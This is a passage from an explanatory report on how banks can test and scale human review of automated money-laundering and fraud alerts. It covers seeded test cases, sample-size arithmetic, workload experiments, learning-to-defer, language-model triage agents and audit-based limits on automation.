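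Comparing a reviewer's override rate with the software's error rate can reveal a reviewer who approves almost everything, but matching rates are weak evidence that the reviewer catches errors. Suppose software recommends 1,000 account freezes and 50 are wrong. One reviewer overrides exactly those 50. Another overrides 50 at random, correcting two or three mistakes and releasing about 47 accounts that the bank should have frozen. Both override 5% of the freezes, which matches the software's error rate, but the second reviewer leaves about 95 wrong outcomes, nearly twice the 50 there would have been without any review.

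Override rates are even harder to interpret in an alert queue, where closing an alert overrides the software. If 20 of 1,000 alerts are true, a perfect reviewer closes the other 980, an override rate of 98%. A reviewer who escalates 20 alerts at random has the same override rate but will usually catch none of the crimes.

Agreement between two reviewers is also a weak test of whether they catch errors. If each reviewer escalates a random 4.5% of alerts, they will agree on about 91% of all alerts by chance. A bank that reports 91% agreement between its first and second reviewers may have shown nothing about their skill.

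To learn the software's own error rate, a bank needs experienced people to fully assess a random sample of its alerts without seeing what the analysts decided. Below-threshold testing covers some of the cases the software never flagged.

### What the Joint Research Centre's experiment measured

A high override rate can also hide how much the software influences people. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran its experiment with hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describe three stages:

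1. The researchers recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants". They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance, and decided how much of a loan to repay in a game with real money.
2. The researchers trained models to predict how well applicants did. The "generic" models used gender and nationality among other details, while the "fair" ones left these two out.
3. Each of 1,411 professionals chose between applicants in 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed. About a third had no AI, a third had a fair model and a third had a generic one, which strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

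The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, but those with a fair model were no more likely to follow it than the others. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly higher grade, these professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance, so a log of overrides would have made them look very independent.

The professionals' choices still varied with the software they used. Those without AI favoured women, those with the fair model showed no such preference, and those with the generic model discriminated against women and Italians. The researchers could see this only because they had a comparison group without AI.

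Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow the software, rather than automation bias. Most would have earned significantly more by following either model. In the mammography experiments, by contrast, readers followed wrong suggestions too readily, so a bank can't assume which way its own analysts will err.

The experiment did not vary workload, and adding up numbers is not much like a real job. An employer would also rarely tell staff outright that its software may lead them to discriminate. But the experiment's design, with random assignment and a group working unaided, would suit a bank well.

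In follow-up interviews for the study summarised in EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), participants said they had no feedback on whether their decisions or the AI's were right. Bank analysts also lack this feedback. The summary recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance.

### Seeded cases

Seeded cases can supply that feedback. Airport security has used them for more than two decades in a method called threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. Screeners who report the item see a message that it was fictional, and those who let the bag pass see that they missed it. Supervisors can measure detection rates during ordinary shifts, and screeners get practice with objects they would otherwise almost never see.

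Evans and colleagues used the same method in their mammography study. Their radiologists missed far more of the seeded cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory, so a laboratory test can greatly overstate how well reviewers catch errors at work.

*Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), a non-binding guideline on Article 14 from the Spanish AI supervisory agency, AESIA, describes a "forced error" mode that makes a system produce some wrong outputs on purpose. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it only before launch and in training. In one example, an insulin system proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor must notice it, mark it as wrong and enter the right one. In another, software proposes an amount of aid that doesn't fit a family's income.

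AESIA rules out using the mode in live operation because a planted error could cause a real one. That is clearly right for insulin, but a planted bank alert is much safer because the customer can be fictional, so nobody is hurt if the analyst closes it. The bank still has to intercept an escalated test case before anyone files a report about a person who doesn't exist. In fraud monitoring, it also has to make sure analysts don't let a real payment expire while they work on a test.

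The same guideline usually recommends that a person validate every action of a high-risk system, even when there are many. A forced-error test with a few cases and plenty of time wouldn't show whether reviewers could validate every action at the real volume.

### How many cases a test needs

A perfect score on a short test is weak evidence. A reviewer who misses 14% of true cases still has about a 5% chance of catching 20 out of 20. By the usual 95% standard, no misses in 20 seeded cases therefore rules out only a miss rate above about 14%. In general, if a reviewer misses none of n cases, the highest plausible miss rate m is given by:

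(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly m = 3 / n

Instead of seeding, the bank can have a second person re-review alerts that analysts have closed. To show that fewer than one closure in 1,000 is wrong, it needs about 3,000 re-reviews that find no errors. At 20 minutes each, that is 1,000 hours, or more than eight analysts for a month. If the second reviewers find a single error, the bank needs about 4,700 re-reviews to support the same claim. The second reviewers will also miss some errors. If they recognise only three-quarters of wrong closures, the bank needs about 4,000 re-reviews that find no errors.

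A limit of one wrong closure in 1,000 is less strict than it sounds when nearly all alerts are harmless. In the example with 20 true alerts, closing everything unread produces only 20 wrong closures in 1,000, so getting down to one means catching about 95% of the true alerts. With seeded cases, a bank can show a detection rate of 95% with 59 cases and no misses, because every case tests whether the analyst recognises a crime, whereas most re-reviews look at alerts that were harmless.

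Those 59 cases would describe the team as a whole, but spread over 40 analysts they come to one or two each, far too few to judge anyone individually. Real miss rates are also unlikely to be zero, and measuring them takes more cases. When reviewers miss 15 of 50, as the radiologists did in the clinic, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 44%.

### Do seeded cases overstate detection?

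Seeded cases can make reviewers look better than they are. The easiest test cases to find are old crimes that somebody has already caught, and the crimes that go undetected are probably harder to recognise. Analysts may also learn to spot the tests, for example by noticing that a fictional customer's account history is too short, and they may warn each other.

Adding cases can also change the behaviour the bank wants to measure, because people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. This effect is small if the bank adds few cases. With 100 seeded crimes a month, the share of true cases in the invented bank's queue would rise only from 1.6% to 1.8%.

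A bank can estimate how much seeded tests overstate analysts' ability to catch crimes by using a ratio that Ghanem proposes for software checkers. The ratio is the miss rate on real flaws divided by the miss rate on independently planted flaws. Suppose analysts miss 10% of seeded crimes, and a full re-review of 1,000 ordinary alerts shows that they missed five of 20 real ones, or 25%. The ratio is 2.5, so the seeded test greatly understates how often analysts miss real crimes. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 20 real crimes, and the true ratio would be higher if the re-review also missed some.

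The bank can make seeded alerts harder to recognize by building them from crimes that its analysts once missed, such as those found in a look-back review, and by replacing them regularly. It can also ask a few experienced analysts to separate seeded alerts from real ones. If they can't, their colleagues probably can't tell the difference during normal work either.

The objection matters most when a bank wants to state its true detection rate. Even then, an inflated score can reveal a serious problem, such as analysts missing 40% of cases that are easier than real crimes. The objection matters less when the bank compares detection under two workloads using the same cases, since the cases are equally artificial in both.

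### European and international standards

European standards bodies are drafting a standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards institute, published its edition of the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. It has clauses titled "Reaction timeframe", "Overload and conflict" and "Testing for automation bias".

The final version could follow fairly quickly. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025), the standards bodies agreed in October 2025 that key AI drafts could be published without a formal vote if the vote at the enquiry stage was positive.

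The standard is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British standards body's page on the draft. A software supplier can test for automation bias in a laboratory, but it doesn't control how many alerts each bank gives each analyst. The AI Act's high-risk rules exclude most bank monitoring, so most banks would be following the standard by choice.

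The Spanish guideline still refers readers to Part 1 of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) for human oversight. That reference is out of date, because the May 2026 draft of Part 1 covers only logging.

ISO/IEC's draft *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) applies to organisations of every type, but as guidance it is unlikely to set a detection rate that reviewers must reach. The draft reached the ballot stage on 24 November 2025, and comments closed in Germany on 16 February 2026.

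### A workload test for a bank

A bank doesn't have to wait for these standards to find out how workload affects its analysts. The invented bank could have each of its 40 analysts work at three speeds, in random order, and review 400 alerts at each:

| Alerts per analyst per day | Time available per alert | Working days for 400 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 minutes | 20 |
| 40 | 10 minutes | 10 |
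| 70 | 5.7 minutes | 6 |

The test then compares each analyst's results at different speeds, so differences in skill between analysts don't distort the comparison. The heaviest workload is the one analysts have today if they open every alert, so they never have to rush more than they already do.

In each batch of 400 alerts, the bank hides eight seeded crimes and eight cases that look suspicious but have an innocent explanation. The innocent cases show whether an analyst is catching crimes simply by escalating everything. Every batch contains the same number of each, so seeded crimes are equally rare at every review speed. The bank also rotates the cases between speeds so that no speed gets easier cases than another.

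The eight crimes would raise the share of true cases in the queue from 1.6% to about 3.6%. Analysts may therefore do somewhat better in the test than in ordinary work, but this should affect all three workloads about equally.

If the software attaches a risk score to each alert, the bank should give half the seeded cases a misleading one. For every workload, it then records:

- **Detection:** the share of seeded crimes that analysts escalate, and the share of harmless cases they escalate by mistake.
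- **Time:** how long analysts actively work on each alert, and which parts of the file they open.
- **Overrides:** how often they depart from the score when it is right, and how often when it is wrong.

Time records matter because people don't always divide limited time sensibly. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check 82 AI-graded exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. An analyst with 70 alerts might also try to check every one, or might spend most of the day on ten, and the average time per alert would be the same in both cases.

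With 40 analysts, the test produces 320 reviews of seeded crimes at each workload. Roughly 290 independent reviews per workload would give about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 20% to 30%. The extra reviews are useful because reviews by the same analyst, or of the same case, are not fully independent.

The test is expensive. Over about two months, analysts on the lighter workloads would open around 55,000 fewer alerts, and the bank would need about 22 temporary reviewers to cover the shortfall at the current pace. Running the test with 12 analysts would reduce that to six or seven temporary reviewers, but with 96 reviews of seeded crimes at each workload, the bank could reliably detect only a large difference between workloads, such as 12% against 30%.

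Suppose the full test gave the following results, and the bank applied them to a month's alerts, choosing at random which ones to review when it could not cover them all:

| Alerts per analyst per day | Seeded crimes caught | Harmless cases escalated | Real crimes the team would catch in a month | Harmless alerts it would escalate in a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 85% | 2% | 193 | 283 |
| 40 | 75% | 3% | 340 | 850 |
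| 70 | 50% | 6% | 397 | 2,976 |

In these invented figures, analysts have the best detection rate per alert at the slowest speed, but the team catches the fewest crimes because it never opens most of the alerts. Moving from 20 alerts a day to 40 catches 147 more crimes, with about four extra harmless escalations for each additional crime caught. Moving from 40 to 70 catches only 57 more, with about 37 extra harmless escalations for each. A bank would choose the slowest speed if it looked only at detection per alert, and the fastest if it looked only at the number of crimes caught.

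Ghanem predicts that, when there are many actions to check, auditing a sample catches more errors than having people approve every one, but has not tested this. On the figures above, carefully reviewing a random sample would catch more crimes than skimming every alert only if detection at the fastest speed fell below about 24%. That threshold would be higher for a bank that ranks its alerts well, because its careful reviews would go to the alerts most likely to be crimes.

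Six days at 70 alerts a day may also be too short to show how months of that workload affect analysts. The bank could keep placing a few seeded cases in the live queue after the test, and repeat the full comparison when it changes its software or when the number of alerts per analyst exceeds the highest level tested.

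## Ways to match alert volume to review capacity

A bank whose tests show that its analysts miss too many crimes can hire more analysts or send them fewer alerts. Sending fewer is usually cheaper, but the bank then needs a way to check what the unread alerts contained.

### Hiring

Hiring more analysts increases review capacity without changing the alerts. The invented bank has 40 analysts and would need 141 to assess every alert in full. If an analyst costs $100,000 a year, the extra 101 would cost $10.1 million, and the team would fully review about 6,900 more true alerts each year. That is roughly $1,500 per additional alert, which seems reasonable if analysts recognise most of these alerts as true and the typical crime does more than $1,500 of harm.

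Evidence from patent offices suggests that reviewers would do better work with more time for each alert. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application after certain promotions. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

Hiring fails when alerts keep growing faster than the team. If alerts grow by a fraction g each year and a bank multiplies its team by k once, it gains:

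extra years = ln(k) / ln(1 + g)

Doubling the review team covers 2.6 years of growth if alerts increase by 30% a year, and about seven years if they increase by 10%. Adding the same number of people every year delays the shortfall further, but compound growth eventually overtakes those additions, so the team keeps up only if it grows by the same percentage as its alerts.

Naito developed this argument for patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone may submit work and AI makes submissions easy to write. It applies less strictly to a bank, which chooses its customers and earns money from them. A bank can therefore often afford to hire reviewers as it grows, although Block had that option and still fell behind on reviewing alerts.

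### Better detection

A more accurate system can help analysts find more crimes in the same number of hours. The Singapore bank OCBC uses a model to look for money mules, people whose accounts receive the proceeds of fraud and pass them on. It scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, of which analysts can investigate about 100. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, who built the system at the bank, describe it in *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026). The model combines 280 measures, such as a customer's activity over 7 days compared with their activity over 180 days. A language model then writes a plain-language explanation of which measures raised the score.

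Under the bank's earlier rules, analysts confirmed 61% of alerts as mules. With the model, they confirmed 89%, and monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. Confirmed mules therefore rose from about 129 to about 269 a month, and false alerts fell from about 82 to about 33.

This is one of the few results from a live system, and it is impressive, but the bank didn't run the two systems side by side on randomly divided customers. Analysts also saw the model's explanation when they made their decisions, which could have swayed some of them. The model's inputs include the number of police orders a customer has received, so some of the people it found may already have been noticed by the police. The share of alerts that analysts confirm also doesn't measure how many mules scored just below the threshold.

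That last number can be very large. In *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, Nahimana and Gaba (2026) designed a monitoring system for phone-based payments in Rwanda and tested it on synthetic data. The test period had 1.43 million transactions, of which 1,697 were laundering. They compared a machine-learning model with simple rules that flagged very large payments and cross-border ones. The hours below assume 20 minutes per alert.

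| What analysts review | Alerts | Laundering transactions among them | Share of alerts that are true | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, strict threshold | 72 | 64 (3.8%) | 89% | 24 |
| Model, top 1% of scores | 14,257 | 236 (13.9%) | 1.7% | 4,750 |
| Model, top 5% of scores | 71,284 | 580 (34.2%) | 0.8% | 23,800 |
| Simple rules | 152,464 | 525 (30.9%) | 0.3% | 50,800 |

With the strict threshold, 89% of alerts were true, the same figure as at OCBC, but the model missed 96% of the laundering. A manager who saw only the first figure would think the system was excellent.

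Nahimana and Gaba chose that threshold because it suits a small team. At a hypothetical 5 million transactions a day, it would generate about 255 alerts, enough work for 14 analysts. They calculate that this is roughly a thousandth of the workload the rules would create. But the rules, though crude, flagged eight times as much laundering as the model did at this threshold. The third row of the table is a better argument for the model, which there finds more laundering than the rules do with less than half the alerts.

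If a bank moved from the strict threshold to the top 1% of scores, its analysts would see 172 more laundering transactions but spend about 27 more hours on review for each one. A bank may reasonably decide that this is too much, but it should make that decision knowing how much laundering its analysts would not see. The exact figures come from simulated criminals, and Nahimana and Gaba warn against reading them as a forecast for any real payment system.

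### Matching alerts to analysts

A bank can also make better use of the same review hours by assigning each alert to whoever is most likely to judge it correctly. Methods called learning to defer do this by predicting whether each analyst, or the software itself, would be right about a case. Without a limit on workload, such a method could send every alert to the best analyst.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, add those limits. Their method, DeCCaF, works as follows:

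1. One model learns from past alerts how likely a case is to be fraud.
2. A second model learns how likely each analyst is to judge a given case correctly. It needs only one analyst's decision on each past alert, which is what a bank normally has.
3. Both models give more weight to costly errors. In the main setting, missing one fraud is as bad as wrongly rejecting about 17 honest applicants.
4. The bank states how many alerts each analyst can take that day.
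5. A solver looks at the whole batch and searches for the assignment with the most expected correct decisions, within everyone's limit.

Assigning alerts as a batch can produce more correct decisions than assigning them one at a time. Suppose two analysts each have time for one more alert. The senior analyst has a 90% chance of being right about the first alert and 80% about the second. The junior analyst has an 85% chance on the first and 50% on the second. A method that assigns alerts one at a time gives the first to the senior analyst and the second to the junior, for 1.4 expected correct decisions. Swapping the assignments raises this to 1.65.

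The researchers tested DeCCaF on synthetic applications for bank accounts, with teams of nine simulated analysts. It reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. In one of the two scenarios with the main cost setting, the cost of errors per 100 alerts was 4.6 when software decided alone, 4.0 when alerts were assigned at random to analysts and software, and 3.4 with DeCCaF. DeCCaF beat an earlier learning-to-defer method in five of six scenarios, but did no better than random assignment in the sixth.

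Much the same team had less success a year earlier. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) created 50 synthetic analysts with varied habits, including some easily swayed by the software's score and some unfair to older applicants. It then tested ways of assigning cases to them under 300 combinations of workload limits, absences and team members. With the full mix of analysts, random assignment beat both methods that tried to predict individual analysts' mistakes. In a typical scenario, the error score was 753 for random assignment, 780 for either predictive method and 918 for software alone. The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few frauds to learn which analysts miss them. The more elaborate predictive method did better when all the analysts had simple, predictable habits.

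So most of the benefit in that test came from human review itself, and less came from how cases were assigned to reviewers. The simulated analysts in both papers also stay equally accurate however many alerts they have, so neither test can show how fatigue affects a team's accuracy. Learning to defer doesn't give analysts more hours either, so the software decides the remaining cases once they reach capacity.

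A bank would also need a lot of data. DeCCaF was trained on about 2,900 past decisions per analyst, or roughly seven months of work at 20 alerts a day, each labelled with the correct answer. Fraud teams usually learn the correct answer eventually, but money-laundering teams rarely do.

If the method keeps sending the hardest alerts to the best analyst, that person's error rate will rise and may look worse than a weaker colleague's. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and provide new training data.

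### Language models that triage alerts

Language models can now read the file behind an alert, search for more evidence and recommend closing or escalating it. The most detailed recent test comes from computer security, where teams also get too many alerts, few of them from real attacks. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of network records and gave AI agents 1,247 alerts to investigate, 225 of them caused by an attack.

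They first tried five common ways of organising an agent's work. All five missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2%. The records of the investigations point to several reasons:

- **Empty searches.** Agents often treated a search that found nothing as evidence that nothing was wrong. One type of agent dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, but 30.3% when at least one search returned something.
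- **Self-review.** Asking an agent to reconsider its own decision did more harm than good. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions and spoiled 79 right ones.
- **Weak grounds for closing.** Four of the five designs had found less evidence before closing an alert than before escalating one, although closing it meant that nobody would look again.

The researchers then built a system called AIDA to address these faults. One agent gathers evidence and makes a decision. A second sees the evidence and the decision, but not the reasoning behind it, and looks for errors in the decision. A third makes the final decision, and it needs stronger evidence to close an alert than the earlier designs did. If something important is missing, it starts another search. AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people, which is close to the minimum because 18.0% of the alerts were attacks.

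All six systems ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Newer models are far better, so the 40% miss rate is a poor guide to how a current model would perform. The way AIDA divides the work may matter more than the model, since a small open model, Qwen3.5 9B, did almost as well in AIDA as GPT-4.1.

The test was also easier than a bank's queue, where the rules that launderers trigger are usually triggered by honest customers too. In the test, two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Anyone who knew this could have escalated every alert from those two rules, closed the rest and missed only 2.2% of attacks. The agents did not know it, so their success is still some evidence of skill.

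AIDA's error rates would probably not hold at the hypothetical bank, but if they did, AIDA would pass on about 775 of the 800 true alerts and fewer than 600 harmless ones each month. Reviewing them would take about 450 of the bank's 4,800 monthly review hours. That reduction would appeal to a bank, but it should verify the error rates before relying on them.

Results for money laundering are less striking so far. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes a system in which a language model must cite a specific record or policy for each claim. The system is also tested by changing a key fact, such as removing a payment to a risky counterparty, and checking that the recommendation and the reasons change sensibly. On synthetic data, 98% of the citations were valid, but the system scored 0.62 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of alerts needing escalation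 that it escalated with the share of its escalations that were right. If the two shares were equal, it would miss 38% of the alerts that needed escalating. A system can therefore cite valid sources and still make the wrong decision, and analysts may check an explanation less when it is neatly referenced.

US examiners expect someone independent to validate a bank's monitoring, and software that closes alerts is part of that monitoring. The Dutch central bank faulted bunq for closing alerts with reasoning the regulator could not follow, so a bank would be wise to record the evidence behind the model's decisions as well as the decisions themselves. Closing an alert is legally easier to automate than a freeze because it does not directly harm the customer.

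Small technical choices can also change how much work reaches reviewers. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) used GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions from the UK Parliament by topic under eight reasonable set-ups. Accuracy varied little, from 68.2% to 70.3%. But a rule that sent every answer with a score below 0.99 to a person would have flagged 0.9% of answers under one set-up and 41.0% under another. Part of the gap comes from how the experiment extracted the scores, since some set-ups produced text before the answer. A bank could make the same mistake when extracting its own scores. On 50,800 alerts, those shares would mean about 460 or 20,800 reviews.

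### Does checking the software use up the time it saves?

Naito objects that when one AI system checks another, somebody must still check the system doing the checking. If an analyst has to reread every alert that a model closes, the bank saves no analyst time.

Adding a second model to check the first does little to make up for limited review capacity, because it will not catch mistakes that both models make. In Yorke's experiment, all eight set-ups gave the same answer on 191 questions where the human coders had given a different one.

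People can check a random sample of the alerts the model closes. The sample size depends on how low an error rate the bank wants to demonstrate, and hardly at all on the number of closures. About 3,000 re-reviews without an error, or 1,000 hours of work, would support a claim that fewer than one in 1,000 closures is wrong, whether the model closed 50,000 alerts or 5 million. Criminals change their methods, so the sample goes out of date and the bank has to keep paying for new audits.

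Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, works out what this costs. A fraud model gives each payment a score, and the bank would like to approve the low scores and block the high ones automatically. Deng's procedure allows this only where recent evidence supports it:

1. The bank picks a random share of payments, say 10%, for an analyst to audit whatever their score.
2. It waits until the truth about those payments is known, which can take days or months.
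3. For each possible threshold, it counts the errors among the audited payments and calculates the highest error rate that is still plausible.
4. It adds an allowance for the age of the evidence, equal to the average age multiplied by the fastest change in risk that the bank considers possible.
5. If the total is below a limit set in advance, the software may act alone. Otherwise analysts keep reviewing those payments.

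The fourth step is always necessary. Two banks could have identical records up to today, yet every payment the software approves this morning could be honest at one bank and fraudulent at the other. No calculation on past data could distinguish the two banks, so any guarantee about current risk needs an assumption about how fast that risk can change.

In Deng's worked example, the bank had audited 6,643 payments in the low-score group, and 85 (1.28%) were fraud. The highest plausible fraud rate for the group was 1.906%, just under the 2% limit, so the software could approve 2,777 of that day's 3,267 payments. Analysts reviewed the other 490 and audited 308 of the approved payments, for a total of 798. The actual fraud rate among the approved payments was 1.48%.

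That calculation assumed that risk stays constant. The audits were 15 days old on average, so if the fraud rate could rise by even 0.01 percentage points a day, the total would reach 2.06% and the bank would have to choose a lower threshold.

In this dataset of online purchases, the software handled 84% of payments on average when Deng assumed no change, 53% with an assumed rise of 0.02 percentage points a day, and only 5% with a rise of 0.05. The bank has to choose the assumed daily rise before it looks at the audit errors, and there is no reliable way to estimate it.

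Auditing too few or too many payments increases the analysts' workload. When 5% of payments were audited, analysts had to review 27.0% of all payments, because there was too little evidence to automate more. That share fell to 23.2% when 10% were audited, but rose to 37.6% when 30% were audited, because the audits themselves took up time. The workload can also peak well above its average. On a set of card payments, analysts reviewed 46% of payments on average but had to review all of them at the busiest times.

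Deng simulated the audits on public datasets, so no real analysts took part. The procedure also protects customers and banks only if the limit is strict enough. In one test, it still automated 99% of decisions under the most pessimistic assumption, which Deng had expected to stop automation entirely. This was probably because only 1.3% of the cases were fraud, so the procedure could approve nearly all of them and stay below the 2% limit.

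A bank could easily make this mistake with an alert queue. Only 1.6% of the invented bank's alerts are true, so a 2% limit on wrong closures would let the software close every alert. A limit of 0.1% would be more sensible and would allow about 50 wrong closures a month. For money laundering, the bank would also have to treat an experienced analyst's judgement as the correct answer.

### An open cap on review

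If alerts still exceed capacity after all this, somebody has to decide which ones go unread. Naito's Flow-by-Flow proposal, meant for patent offices, courts and journals, would make that decision openly. An institution would fix the number of hours its reviewers spend each week, say 100, and stop reviewing when those hours run out. It would estimate the work each submission needs from things anyone can count, such as pages or patent claims. Ordinary submissions would join the queue directly. People who submit unusually long documents, or unusually many, would first have to spend time, for example by waiting at an office that checks their identity.

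The cap ensures that reviewers are never rushed, but the queue can still grow. If the institution admits more alerts than its reviewers can finish, the backlog grows without end. If alerts keep increasing by a steady percentage while review capacity stays fixed, the share the institution can admit without a growing backlog falls towards zero. For example, if the invented bank's alerts grew by 20% a year and its team stayed the same size, coverage would fall from 28% to 11% in five years and to below 5% in ten.

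In simulations with assumed growth rates, Naito's design postponed overload by a median of three years compared with adding reviewers alone. This advantage disappeared in most runs if people learned to get around the scoring within about six years. Limiting how many documents each person may submit would not be enough by itself, because people could use AI to make each one longer.

Much of Naito's proposal would make no sense in a bank. Customers do not submit their own alerts, and having to wait in an office would not deter a launderer. Naito also wants to admit work without judging its content, whereas a bank should put the most suspicious alerts first. But banks could usefully adopt the proposal's openness about limits. U.S. Bank's caps also kept the workload within capacity, but the bank hid the reason for them and stopped testing what they excluded. With an open cap, a bank would count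 the alerts left unread, review a sample of them each month, and report the count and the sample results to the board and the regulator. The cap could still break US rules if staffing alone determined it, but the people who control the budget could no longer claim not to know about the unread alerts.

### Approving the system instead of relying on the reviewer

Ben Green, a researcher on public policy and algorithms, doubts that a reviewer at the end of the process is the right safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green argues that these policies rely on abilities that reviewers often lack, so requiring a human check can make a faulty system look acceptable. Yorke cites the same concern about reviewers' abilities and finds that 37 UK and EU documents on public-sector AI call for testing and oversight but leave many of the measures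 and thresholds to the organisations.

Green would put the main safeguard before deployment. A government agency would have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that any planned human oversight will work. The public could then examine that case, and the agency would need approval to proceed. A bank could similarly be required to show a regulator, using seeded cases and the planned number of alerts per analyst, that its reviewers catch enough errors. This process could not be fully public, because launderers would learn the alert thresholds. Approval should also lapse if the workload rises above the level tested. Otherwise, a bank could win approval at 20 alerts per analyst per day and then increase the load to 70.

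Relying on individual reviewers is also unfair to them. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, calls the person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In Naito's summary, the human in the loop absorbs the responsibility without having meaningful control. When an analyst closes a true alert after six minutes, the record carries the analyst's signature, not that of the manager who set the workload. Senior staff can also be blamed, as when FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, a senior executive at U.S. Bank, but such cases are rare.

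The best argument for case-by-case review is that approval is based on a system's average performance, which doesn't show whether it is right about a particular customer. If a system is right about 99% of account freezes, one in a hundred frozen customers has still done nothing wrong and may have rent to pay. Only someone who looks at that case can learn about an inheritance or a new food stall that explains the activity. Green's approach also depends on these reviews for its evidence. Deng's result shows that past data alone cannot establish that a system is working now, so people must keep judging individual cases to know whether the approval is still deserved.

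Green does not rule out human review where evidence shows that it works, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. A bank could have a person review each decision that directly harms a customer, and let software close alerts only to the extent that the results of random audits justify it. At the invented bank, reviewing 2,000 proposed freezes a month would take about 670 of the team's 4,800 hours. The audits could take another 1,000 hours, leaving about 3,100 for the alerts that the software is not allowed to close.
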